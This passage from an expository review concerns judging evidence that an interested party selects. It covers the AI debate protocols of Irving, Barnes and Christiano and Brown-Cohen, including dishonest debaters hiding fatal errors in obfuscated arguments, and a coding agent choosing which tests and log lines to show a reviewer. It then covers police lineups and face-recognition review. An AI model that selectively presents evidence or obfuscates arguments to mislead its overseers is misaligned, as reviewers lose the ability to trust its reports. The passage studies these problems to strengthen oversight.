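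Iakovlev and Liang (2024) point out in *The Value of Context* that Di Tillio and colleagues assume everyone knows how the signals arise. Iakovlev and Liang drop that assumption and suppose that a person choosing which facts to show an evaluator does not know in advance what most of them imply. The expected benefit of choosing well then shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. It need not shrink if a few facts matter most or if the person already knows what some of them imply. The second exception probably covers a coding agent, which knows that reviewers like passing tests.

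Real judges may not make the right correction even when they could. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of the model by Di Tillio and colleagues. People playing researchers selected samples much as the theory predicted, but people playing evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

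### Two selectors with opposed aims

A judge who can't detect an omission may be able to rely on someone else to point it out. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result of Milgrom and Roberts (1986) for senders who can stay silent but cannot lie. The judge learns the full truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the judge to know it. When two AI systems defend different answers and one is right, the system defending the right answer wants the judge to know the truth.

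The result does not help a judge who could not understand the full evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for such a judge, based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debaters don't have to present every relevant fact, because each can concentrate on the other's weakest point. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice may reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may answer that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument but treats it as evidence about the others, because each debater would have chosen a better line if one existed.

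A counting problem shows how debate can reduce a large question to one that a judge can check. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then split the disputed half in the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with the same abilities who checks one AI's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions have a short proof that can be checked quickly.

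They also ran a small experiment with a judge that was not trained to account for selection. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole digit then argued for different answers and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, so the judge was more accurate with pixels chosen by opponents than with random ones. The honest debater's win rate was 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false answer in advance.

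In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one but also ignores why the debater chose it. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the true answer wins, because the honest debater can reveal every fact alone. With one turn fewer, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. For example, if the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on, a judge who has seen all but one switch still has no idea which it is. A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns by raising unlikely problems that each take a turn to dispel.

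### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. The theorem allows this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

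Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which, and splitting the range further doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this argument, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

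Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random will find the error 1% of the time. The flawed argument therefore passes the check 99% of the time, while a sound one always passes, so passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 in favor of soundness. The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

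One possible solution is to ban this kind of splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because an AI may reach its answer by a short method of its own, while the version a person could follow is too long to write down.

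### Debating probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting of claims but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At each stage the rules compare Bob's earlier probability with the one his new estimates imply, and at the last stage a human judgement replaces his estimate. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she named the direction of his error correctly.

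Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither Bob nor Alice knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims at the next stage, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding an error from everyone, including herself.

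For an honest Alice to win, we must assume that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, and an error rate of 0.1% per step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

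With these assumptions, an honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of splitting. For any prover, whether or not its argument is stable, some estimator can limit the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover gets right, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of the honest prover's guaranteed average. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per stage. Alice must therefore split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

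A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The corrected theorem covers average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in individual debates. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds almost optimally to whatever the prover does. Nobody yet knows how many real questions have stable arguments. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses even when both debaters know the claim is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated argument for a false claim.

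In the payment example, Alice would need enough tests that the case for the patch would hold even if any one of them were in doubt. If the patch depended on a single assumption about what the payment provider does when a connection drops, Bob could give that assumption a low probability, and the patch might fail review even if it was sound.

### What each model assumes the judge knows

The models make very different assumptions about how much the judge knows about the selection.

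| Model | What the judge knows about the selection |
|---|---|
| Donahue and colleagues | Nothing that they use to correct for it. The algorithm's ranking may pull on their own. |
| Milgrom, full disclosure | What the selector wants, and whether anything is missing. |
| Gao | What the selector wants and how much data selectors tend to have, but not how much this one had. |
| Di Tillio and colleagues | The selection rule and the size of the original sample. |
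| Kovařík and Carey | Nothing. The judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them. |
| Irving and colleagues | Nothing beyond the debate itself. The result relies on an opponent who can find any lie. |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Nothing about why the prover chose the final subclaim. The result relies on the scoring rules and on training. |

The reviewer of the payment patch is probably closest to the receiver in Gao's model. They know the agent wants its patch approved, but not how many tests it ran or how many log lines it read before choosing which to quote, and there is no second agent to tell them.

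## Laboratory studies of police lineups

Lineup experiments show how real people choose when someone else has decided what they see, whereas formal models show how much evidence a judge's choice would provide if the judge behaved as assumed. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a film of a staged crime, do something unrelated for a few minutes and then look at six photographs. Some see a lineup that contains the culprit and others see one with an innocent suspect, so the researchers can measure how often witnesses pick each. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. If the researchers change only the fillers, any difference in these rates comes from the candidate set, because the witnesses' memories are the same on average.

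### Suspects who stand out

In 1986, a woman who had described an attacker with a full beard and afro-style hair picked Leonard Callace from a lineup. Callace had a full beard but straight hair, and the five fillers had only moustaches. He served six years in prison before DNA evidence showed that he was not the attacker. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, asked whether lineups like this make witnesses more willing to choose the suspect (a lower criterion), worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one (lower sensitivity), or both.

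The researchers tested 8,925 people online. Each person watched a 30-second film of a carjacking, a graffiti attack, a mugging or a theft. Every culprit had a distinctive facial feature, such as a scar or a tattoo. After eight minutes of questionnaires and puzzles, the witnesses saw a six-person lineup and were warned that the culprit might not be in it. For three groups, the researchers made the lineup fair by copying the feature onto every filler, pixelating that part of every face, or covering it with a black rectangle. Police use all three methods. For the fourth group they did nothing, so only the suspect had the feature. The innocent suspect in that group had a feature like the culprit's, as he might if the police had arrested him because he fit the witness's description.

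| Witness's choice | Fair lineups (three kinds combined) | Only the suspect has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: suspect | 29% | 57% |
| Culprit present: filler | 35% | 19% |
| Culprit present: nobody | 36% | 25% |
| Culprit absent: suspect | 9% | 36% |
| Culprit absent: filler | 45% | 22% |
| Culprit absent: nobody | 46% | 43% |

The fair culprit-absent lineups had no designated suspect, so the 9% is estimated as one sixth of all the choices witnesses made from them. With the unfair lineup, witnesses identified the culprit nearly twice as often but identified an innocent suspect four times as often. The likelihood ratio of an identification was 3.2 with the fair lineup and 1.6 with the unfair one. If the odds of guilt were even before the lineup, an identification would make guilt 76% likely with a fair lineup and 61% likely with an unfair one.

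A lower criterion alone could produce that fall, just as the lenient reviewer's approval was weaker evidence than the strict reviewer's although both were equally sensitive. To separate sensitivity from the criterion, Colloff and colleagues used the witnesses' confidence ratings. They calculated the two identification rates first for witnesses who were completely confident, then for those at least 90% confident, and so on down. Plotting each pair of rates gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures how well witnesses separate guilty suspects from innocent ones, however readily they choose. Over the range in which witnesses picked an innocent suspect up to 9% of the time, the area was 0.008 for the unfair lineups and 0.015 or 0.016 for the fair ones. Guessing would give about 0.004 and perfect performance 0.09. The unfair lineups therefore reduced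 sensitivity as well as lowering the criterion.

Identifications from the unfair lineups were also less accurate at every level of confidence. Witnesses can often adjust their confidence for a poor memory, but they seem much less able to adjust it for an unfair lineup. Colloff and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Palmer and others, in which distracting people during the crime weakened their memories but did not make a given level of confidence less trustworthy.

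Charman, Wells and Joy reported in 2011 that adding fillers who looked very unlike the culprit made witnesses more confident in their identifications. They called this the *dud effect*. The extra confidence is unwarranted, because a filler whom nobody would choose is not evidence that someone else is the culprit. People may compare their favourite with each alternative in turn, and easily rejecting several alternatives could make the favourite seem a stronger match than it is.

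### Where the mistaken choices go

When the culprit was absent, witnesses were about as likely to pick nobody from a fair lineup as from an unfair one. But in the unfair lineups, where only the suspect had the distinctive feature, he received 62% of the mistaken choices instead of a sixth. Good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing off choices that would otherwise fall on him, an effect researchers call *filler siphoning*.

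Siphoning can make an identification much stronger evidence even if witnesses remember no better. Suppose that 40% of witnesses remember the culprit well enough to recognise him and to notice when he is missing. Of the other 60%, half guess and half pick nobody. In a fair lineup of six, a sixth of the guessers pick the suspect, so witnesses pick a guilty suspect 45% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the suspect stands out so much that every guesser picks him, the rates become 70% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 2.3.

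Smith, Wells and colleagues argued in a 2018 commentary on Colloff's experiment that more similar fillers make a lineup more useful without improving memory performance. Colloff and colleagues think that good fillers also help witnesses use the memories they have. They rely on *diagnostic feature-detection theory*, proposed by Wixted and Mickes in 2014, which holds that witnesses compare the features of each face with their memory of the culprit. A feature that everyone shares cannot help them choose, so they give it less weight and rely more on features that differ. In Callace's lineup, the beard was a poor guide because the police would probably have looked for a bearded suspect anyway. If all six men had had full beards, the witness might have paid more attention to Callace's hair, which did not match the culprit's.

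Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, used an eye tracker to look for this process. They showed 100 students twelve faces and then twelve lineups, each containing one of the faces. In nine of the lineups, the researchers edited the culprit's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six people. Students identified the culprit more accurately from these lineups than from the three control lineups, as the theory predicts. But the students did not look at the shared feature any less, and how much they looked at it did not predict their accuracy.

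The theory could still be right if people discount shared features when they compare a face with memory, without moving their eyes. Less favorably for the theory, Pennekamp and colleagues also suggest that the culprit stands out simply because his nose looks most natural on his own face. All the lineups contained the culprit and the students had to pick someone, so the experiment cannot show whether shared features would also protect an innocent suspect.

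Under both accounts of fair lineups, fillers should share whatever features the witness described. Beyond that, siphoning requires fillers who look plausible to a witness who is guessing, while feature-detection theory requires fillers who differ enough from the suspect for a witness who remembers the culprit to tell them apart.

### How similar the fillers should be

If everyone in a lineup looked identical, the lineup would be perfectly fair but useless, because a witness could not tell the suspect from the others. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) came close to this extreme in *Lineup fairness*, using computer-generated faces that were identical except for one, two or three features. They had 100 students study a face for one second, do a word puzzle for a minute and then look at a lineup of six, and repeated this 18 times.

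| Features that varied | Picked the culprit when present | Picked somebody when the culprit was absent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 72% |
| Two | 76% | 35% |
| Three | 73% | 19% |

Sensitivity was clearly lowest when only one feature varied. It hardly differed between two features and three, so similarity may reduce sensitivity only when it is very high.

Studies with real photographs had suggested that fillers who closely resembled the suspect did little harm. Fitzgerald and colleagues combined nine of these studies in a 2013 meta-analysis. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) reports that witnesses in those studies picked innocent suspects less often when the fillers were highly similar than when they were moderately similar, and picked guilty suspects about equally often. But researchers with small photo collections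 may never have found fillers similar enough to cause trouble. Fitzgerald, Oriet and Price (2015), in *Suspect filler similarity in eyewitness lineups*, therefore made fillers with software that blends faces. Very similar fillers led to fewer correct identifications than moderately similar ones, and did not significantly reduce identifications of innocent suspects.

Officers can match fillers to the suspect or to the witness's description. Matching to the suspect has no natural stopping point, because an officer with enough photographs can keep finding closer lookalikes. Matching to the description can stop once every filler fits it. If the witness described a tall white man in his twenties with short hair and stubble, the fillers should all have those features but may otherwise look different. Someone who knows only the description then has no reason to pick the suspect over a filler, but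 a witness who remembers the culprit's eyes can still use that memory. Psychologists call this useful variety *propitious heterogeneity*. However, the method depends on the description, and witnesses often leave out important details or get them wrong.

Carlson and colleagues tested the two methods on 1,965 people who had watched a film of a man stealing a purse. Witnesses identified him 57% of the time with description-matched fillers and 38% of the time with suspect-matched ones. They picked innocent suspects 21% of the time with description matching and 16% with suspect matching. The area under the ROC curve was significantly larger for description matching (0.052) than for suspect matching (0.037). But there was only one culprit, and he appeared in only one suspect-matched lineup, so some of the difference may come from the five fillers in that lineup.

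The choice of fillers mattered a good deal even when the selection method was the same. Carlson and colleagues put the same innocent suspect in two description-matched lineups. Witnesses picked him 22% of the time from the first and 33% from the second. The second lineup had scored as the fairest of the four culprit-absent, description-matched lineups on a standard measure based on mock witnesses' choices. The researchers re-examined that lineup but could not work out why witnesses picked him so often.

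### Fillers who fit the description but look different

*Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested a combination of the two methods. The researchers began with 328 photographs of men who fitted witnesses' description of a laptop thief. Other people rated how much each man looked like the thief, and the researchers picked a man with an average rating as the innocent suspect. They then chose fillers from the men who looked least, moderately or most like the suspect in the lineup, whether that was the thief or the innocent man.

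More than 10,000 people took part in this experiment and two repeats of it. Witnesses identified the thief 64% of the time with the least similar fillers, 61% with moderately similar ones and 52% with the most similar. They picked the innocent suspect about 5% of the time with each kind. Dissimilar fillers therefore seemed to help witnesses identify the thief without increasing the risk to the innocent suspect. However, none of the three runs found a significant difference in sensitivity, and witnesses picked the innocent suspect so rarely that a small change in that rate could have gone unnoticed.

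Choosing fillers who look unlike the suspect does not, on average, make an innocent suspect stand out. Suppose that the culprit has blue eyes, that the witness did not mention them, and that there are five equally common eye colours. An innocent suspect has blue eyes one time in five. If the police choose a filler whose eyes are a different colour from the suspect's, the filler can have blue eyes only when the suspect does not. The suspect's eyes are another colour four times in five, and the filler's are then blue a quarter of the time. The filler's overall chance of having blue eyes is therefore 4/5 × 1/4, or one in five, so on average he resembles the culprit as much as the innocent suspect does. But if the suspect is guilty, the filler never has blue eyes. The police can use the same rule without knowing whether the suspect is guilty, and only a guilty suspect will tend to stand out.

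This reasoning fails if the fillers don't look like the culprit himself. In a second experiment, again with two repeats, Colloff and colleagues chose fillers by their likeness to the culprit even when the suspect was innocent. Witnesses identified the innocent suspect 10% of the time with the least similar fillers, compared with 3% with the most similar. The innocent suspect looked only moderately like the culprit, but the least similar fillers looked even less like the culprit.

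### A prediction that failed

McKinley and Peterson expected fillers to work best when software rated them as dissimilar to the suspect. Their study is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They downloaded 82,028 prison photographs from Florida and used 53,445 of them. Software recorded 68 points on each face, along with estimates such as the person's age, and placed similar faces close together in a ten-dimensional space. For each suspect, the researchers chose fillers at four distances from the suspect in this space, all of the same race, sex and age group as the suspect.

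Each of the 406 participants saw 24 lineups. The planned analysis found no advantage for dissimilar fillers, and the most similar fillers did slightly better. The next table compares this result with the two experiments by Colloff and colleagues. Each pair of percentages shows how often witnesses picked a guilty suspect and an innocent suspect.

| Experiment | Least similar fillers | Likelihood ratio | Most similar fillers | Likelihood ratio |
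|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloff and colleagues, likeness to the suspect | 64% and 5% | 13 | 52% and 5% | 11 |
| Colloff and colleagues, likeness to the culprit | 62% and 10% | 6 | 49% and 3% | 14 |
| McKinley and Peterson, likeness to the suspect | 80% and 8% | 10 | 73% and 4% | 19 |

The likelihood ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious, so it does not measure sensitivity alone. The areas under the ROC curves are slightly larger for the same kind of filler in each row. McKinley and Peterson planned one-sided tests for a benefit of dissimilar fillers, which could not show that similar fillers were significantly better.

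Their explanation is that the dissimilar fillers made the lineups unfair. They had matched the fillers to the suspect on race, sex and age but not to a witness's description. When the culprit was absent, 30% of the choices from the low-similarity lineups were of the innocent suspect, compared with the 17% expected in a fair lineup. Most faces also lie near the middle of the face space, so the randomly chosen guilty and innocent suspects tended to look fairly alike, and fillers far from the innocent suspect were then far from the culprit too. The study therefore resembles Colloff's second experiment more than the first, and its results follow the same pattern as the second.

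The explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the results. Participants also saw the same photograph of each culprit twice, which could have made recognition easy enough to hide some effects of the fillers. The software gave every measurement equal weight, although people probably rely on some more than others. Pennekamp and colleagues, reviewing earlier research in the introduction to their 2026 eye-tracking experiment, still concluded that the evidence favours dissimilar fillers when everyone in the lineup fits the description. The advice therefore seems reasonable for a suspect who resembles the culprit only by chance, but risky for one who resembles him closely.

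### What a staged crime can measure

Experiments with staged crimes are good for comparing lineups. Researchers know who the culprit is and assign people to lineups at random, and with thousands of participants they can detect even small differences. The absolute rates are much less useful. Witnesses picked the culprit from fair lineups 29% of the time in Colloff's 2016 experiment and at least 73% of the time in McKinley and Peterson's study. The two studies used different films, delays and photographs. Most of these volunteers had watched a short film a few minutes earlier and had nothing at stake, whereas a real witness may have been frightened, may see the lineup weeks later and may believe that a conviction depends on the answer.

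An experiment also cannot show how many real suspects are guilty. Researchers usually make the suspect innocent in about half the lineups, but the proportion in police work depends on how good the evidence is before the police arrange a lineup. Without knowing the real proportion, nobody can turn an experimental likelihood ratio into the probability that a particular suspect is guilty.

The researchers' choice of innocent suspect also directly affects the results. Colloff's 2016 team used men with the culprit's distinctive feature, while the 2021 team used a man of average resemblance to the culprit. McKinley and Peterson picked innocent suspects at random. Carlson and colleagues chose theirs from the men who fitted the description, arguing that police would never arrest someone because he looked like the culprit. Police who search for suspects with face-recognition software, however, do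 something very close to that.

### Suspects found through a resemblance

Fillers chosen to match the witness's description protect an innocent suspect only if he resembles the culprit no more than they do. A man whom the police found by face search, as in the earlier example, probably also resembles the culprit in features the witness never described, such as the eyes and jaw.

A simple model used by Colloff's 2021 team can show the size of the problem. In the model, a face has 20 features, and the witness describes five of them. Each of the other 15 has a one-in-five chance of matching the culprit's by luck. An ordinary innocent suspect who fits the description therefore matches the culprit on about eight features, five from the description and three by luck. So does a filler chosen to fit the description. Suppose face-search software finds an innocent man who matches on 15. The next table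 shows how often each suspect would seem the best match in a lineup of six, given the model's amount of random variation.

| How the police found the suspect | Fillers | Guilty suspect seems best | Innocent suspect seems best | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without using his looks | Fit the description | 90% | 17% | 5.4 |
| By face search | Fit the description | 90% | 64% | 1.4 |
| By face search | Also match the culprit on 15 features | 49% | 17% | 2.9 |

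The calculation assumes that witnesses always pick the best match, so real rates would be lower. It also shows why a test with mock witnesses would miss the problem, because the suspect looks no different from the fillers on the features that mock witnesses know about.

Fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does would restore some of the protection. If the police have a camera image, they could look for such fillers among people known to be innocent whom the same software ranks about as high as the suspect. However, these fillers make a guilty suspect harder for witnesses to recognise, and the ratio stays well below the 5.4 for a suspect whom the police found in another way. Simulations by Colloff and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off. Dissimilar fillers increase the risk that witnesses pick an innocent suspect who closely resembles the culprit, but they still improve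 sensitivity overall unless the two look identical. None of the experiments above tested a suspect whom software had found from a picture of the culprit.

### Fillers that software chooses or makes

Software can easily make fillers too similar. In a 2018 experiment, Bergold and Heaton used facial-matching software to select fillers from photo databases of different sizes. The larger databases gave closer matches and lower accuracy. According to Carlson and colleagues' summary of the results, witnesses identified the culprit less often and picked fillers more often when lineup members were highly similar. Picking a filler does not put an innocent suspect in danger, but the police may lose a witness who would have recognised the culprit in a more varied lineup. Taking the five closest faces from a very large database is therefore a poor way to choose fillers. The software's measure of similarity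 may also differ from human perception. According to a 2025 University of Bristol thesis, selecting fillers with a face-recognition system has potential, but the algorithms need to match human perception better.

Image generators can make fillers from the witness's description without using any real person's photograph, but the suspect's photograph could then stand out as the only real one in the lineup. Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, generated fillers in Adobe Photoshop from prompts such as "a young white male, without beard, medium-length dark-brown hair, slim". Their 766 participants each watched a film of four football fans attacking another fan and then saw four lineups.

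The suspect's real photograph did not stand out among AI-generated fillers. When witnesses saw all six faces at once, they picked an innocent suspect 5% of the time with generated fillers and 10% with photographs from a database. They identified the culprit 30% of the time with generated fillers and 35% with database photographs, so the likelihood ratio was higher with the generated faces (5.5 compared with 3.5). Bell and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate recognition, guessing and choosing the suspect because he stands out. With generated fillers, the estimated rate of choosing him because he stood out was indistinguishable from zero. Witnesses guessed more often with these fillers, probably because the faces looked more like the suspect, but their guesses were spread over the whole lineup. Witnesses did not detect the culprit significantly better with either kind of filler.

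These were favourable conditions for generated faces. The researchers discarded images with obvious flaws and showed the rest at only 142 by 214 pixels, which would have hidden many smaller flaws. Everyone in the lineups was a young white man. Greenspan and Bergold (2025) also found no drawback to synthetic fillers in two studies, but the targets in those studies were white men too.

Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, generate fillers from the suspect's photograph. Their software converts the face into a set of numbers and randomly changes the ones that mostly affect identity. Larger changes make the face less similar to the suspect's, and changes that are too large produce visible flaws. They designed the method to preserve age, sex and ethnicity, but it preserved ethnicity unevenly. Classification software assigned the generated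 face to the suspect's ethnic group 98% of the time for white suspects, 79% for Black suspects and 53% for Asian suspects. With an earlier method, the figures were 18% for Black suspects and 29% for Asian suspects. If an officer used the output without checking it, an Asian suspect could stand out by ethnicity, which fillers are supposed to prevent.

Dörsch and colleagues did check it, and selected seven fillers by hand for each of six suspects. They then showed 452 participants three generated pictures of each suspect, followed by a distracting task and a lineup of eight. Participants picked the right person about 70% of the time, whereas guessing would give 12.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the lineups were fair, because the task was neither trivial nor impossible. But a biased lineup can also produce 70%, as in the example with the guessers.

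Every lineup contained the right person and participants had to pick somebody, so the study doesn't measure how often they would choose an innocent suspect. The fillers could also have given the suspect away, because all seven were variations on his face and he may have been recognizable as their common source. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that witnesses may notice such a source when the faces in a lineup are very similar. Showing the same lineups to people who had never seen the suspects would be a simple way to test this.

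## Laboratory studies of people checking a computer's shortlist

Face-search software compares a picture with a large database and shows a reviewer the closest matches, which may or may not include the person in the picture. In a six-person lineup, the police know that at least five people are innocent, so they can recognize a pick of one of those five as a mistake. They don't know this about anyone on the software's list, so they can't recognize a wrong pick in the same way.

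The reviewer has an advantage over a witness because both pictures are on the screen, so the task doesn't depend on memory. But the software has already compared the same pictures, so the reviewer adds something only by judging them differently.

### Passport officers and face search

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that Australian passport officers use to catch people applying under a second name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with a photograph of the applicant taken, on average, six to ten years earlier. They shuffled the eight faces so that position did not reveal the software's ranking. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or answer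 that the applicant was absent.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Guessing among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time, so all three groups could do the task to some extent. But somebody who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, while catching no fraud. The time limit was probably not the main problem, because 36 students in an earlier experiment without one got only 39% to 45% right, depending on the age of the applicants.

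The officers had worked for the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service were no more accurate. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, but they missed faces that were present about as often as everyone else. The study had only seven examiners and no record of how good they were before they took the job, so it can't separate the effect of training from natural ability.

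In a well-known 1999 experiment, Bruce and others showed people a target face and ten photographs, and the error rate was only 30%. The long gap between passport photographs explains some of the higher error rate in White's study, but not why participants also made so many errors when the applicant was absent, since no older photograph of the applicant was then on the screen. White and colleagues think that a search of a million faces turns up more convincing lookalikes than researchers can find by hand in a small collection. A bigger database gives the software more chances to find the right person but makes the reviewer's job harder.

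On a benchmark of police photographs, this software put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such scores to estimate how accurate the software and the reviewer are together. That is a rough rule, because almost no list in real passport work contains a match. By one estimate, 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. If officers picked someone from half of the lists without a match, they would raise about 200 false alarms for each fraudulent application. In practice, officers are presumably much more willing to answer "absent", which would prevent most of those alarms but also make them miss more frauds.

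### Adding fillers to a face comparison

When police have a picture of the culprit and one suspect, they usually compare the two directly, which is equivalent to a showup. In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) tested whether adding fillers would protect innocent suspects as it does with eyewitnesses. Each of 541 students compared 14 stills from videos of staged crimes with a single photograph and another 14 with a lineup of six, and could always answer that there was no match. The culprit appeared in the photograph or lineup half the time.

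The culprit-absent lineups had six people but no designated suspect, so Yuen had to estimate how often an innocent suspect would be picked. Students picked someone from 59% of these lineups, but their choices were concentrated on some of the faces. By a standard formula, the average lineup had only about three plausible members. An innocent suspect who was one of those three would receive much more than a sixth of the choices. Colloff and colleagues used one sixth for their fair lineups, which assumes that all six faces are equally likely to be picked.

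| Procedure | Culprit picked | Innocent suspect picked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 83% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Lineup, if all six faces are equally tempting | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Lineup, if the suspect is one of the plausible faces | 65% | 23% | 2.8 |

The lineup's advantage therefore depends on perfect fairness. These lineups were not perfectly fair, even though research assistants had chosen every filler to resemble the culprit and fit the culprit's description. A suspect the police found by face search would almost certainly be one of the plausible faces, so the last row is the better guide to the cases in which police would most want extra protection. Yuen reports that Wells suggested making such lineups fairer by running the culprit's picture through a face-search system in another region and using the matches as fillers. These people would look like the culprit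 but would have been too far away to commit the crime. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

Even with a fair lineup, students identified the culprit less often than with a single photograph. They correctly rejected 80% of the single photographs of innocent people but only 41% of the culprit-absent lineups, perhaps because six faces give more chances of a misleading resemblance. The area under the full ROC curve, which also counts rejections and filler picks, was 0.79 for lineups and 0.85 for single photographs. Fillers may help less here than with eyewitnesses because students who can see both pictures make fewer false matches to begin with, which leaves fewer for fillers to divert from innocent suspects.

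An ordinary face-search list is worse than either procedure because it has no fillers, so every wrong pick points to a possible suspect. Yuen estimates that if all six people in the lineups had been suspects, 54% of the identifications would have been correct. That figure leaves out the wrong picks students made in 22% of the lineups that included the culprit. Counting them lowers it to about 45%.

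### Seeing the software's verdict

Reviewers often see the software's conclusion before making their own decision. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with twelve difficult pairs of faces. They analysed the answers of the 343 who had correctly judged two easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw the pairs without labels. For the others, a label above each pair read "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or another human. Each pair had one label on half the labelled surveys and the opposite label on the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

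| Label | Matching pairs judged the same | Different pairs judged the same | Sensitivity (d′) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 3.9 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion, so they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when a pair was already labeled "same". Howard and colleagues found no significant change in sensitivity, so the volunteers were apparently still looking at the faces as carefully as before. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than computers' (8%), but the two sources influenced them equally.

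The effect is real but fairly small. Volunteers who had read the label "same person" still rejected three quarters of the false matches, but they had as much time as they wanted. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely on the software more when they are hurried, and describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed wrong labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's decisions influenced people more when masks hid part of the face. People seem to rely on the label most when they can see least, which is also when a second opinion would be most useful.

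Following good software can still make people more accurate. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that the software helped people notice rare mismatches, although it could also bias them. Howard's labels were right only half the time, so that experiment measured how labels influence people but not how much accurate labels would help them.

### Scores and criminal records

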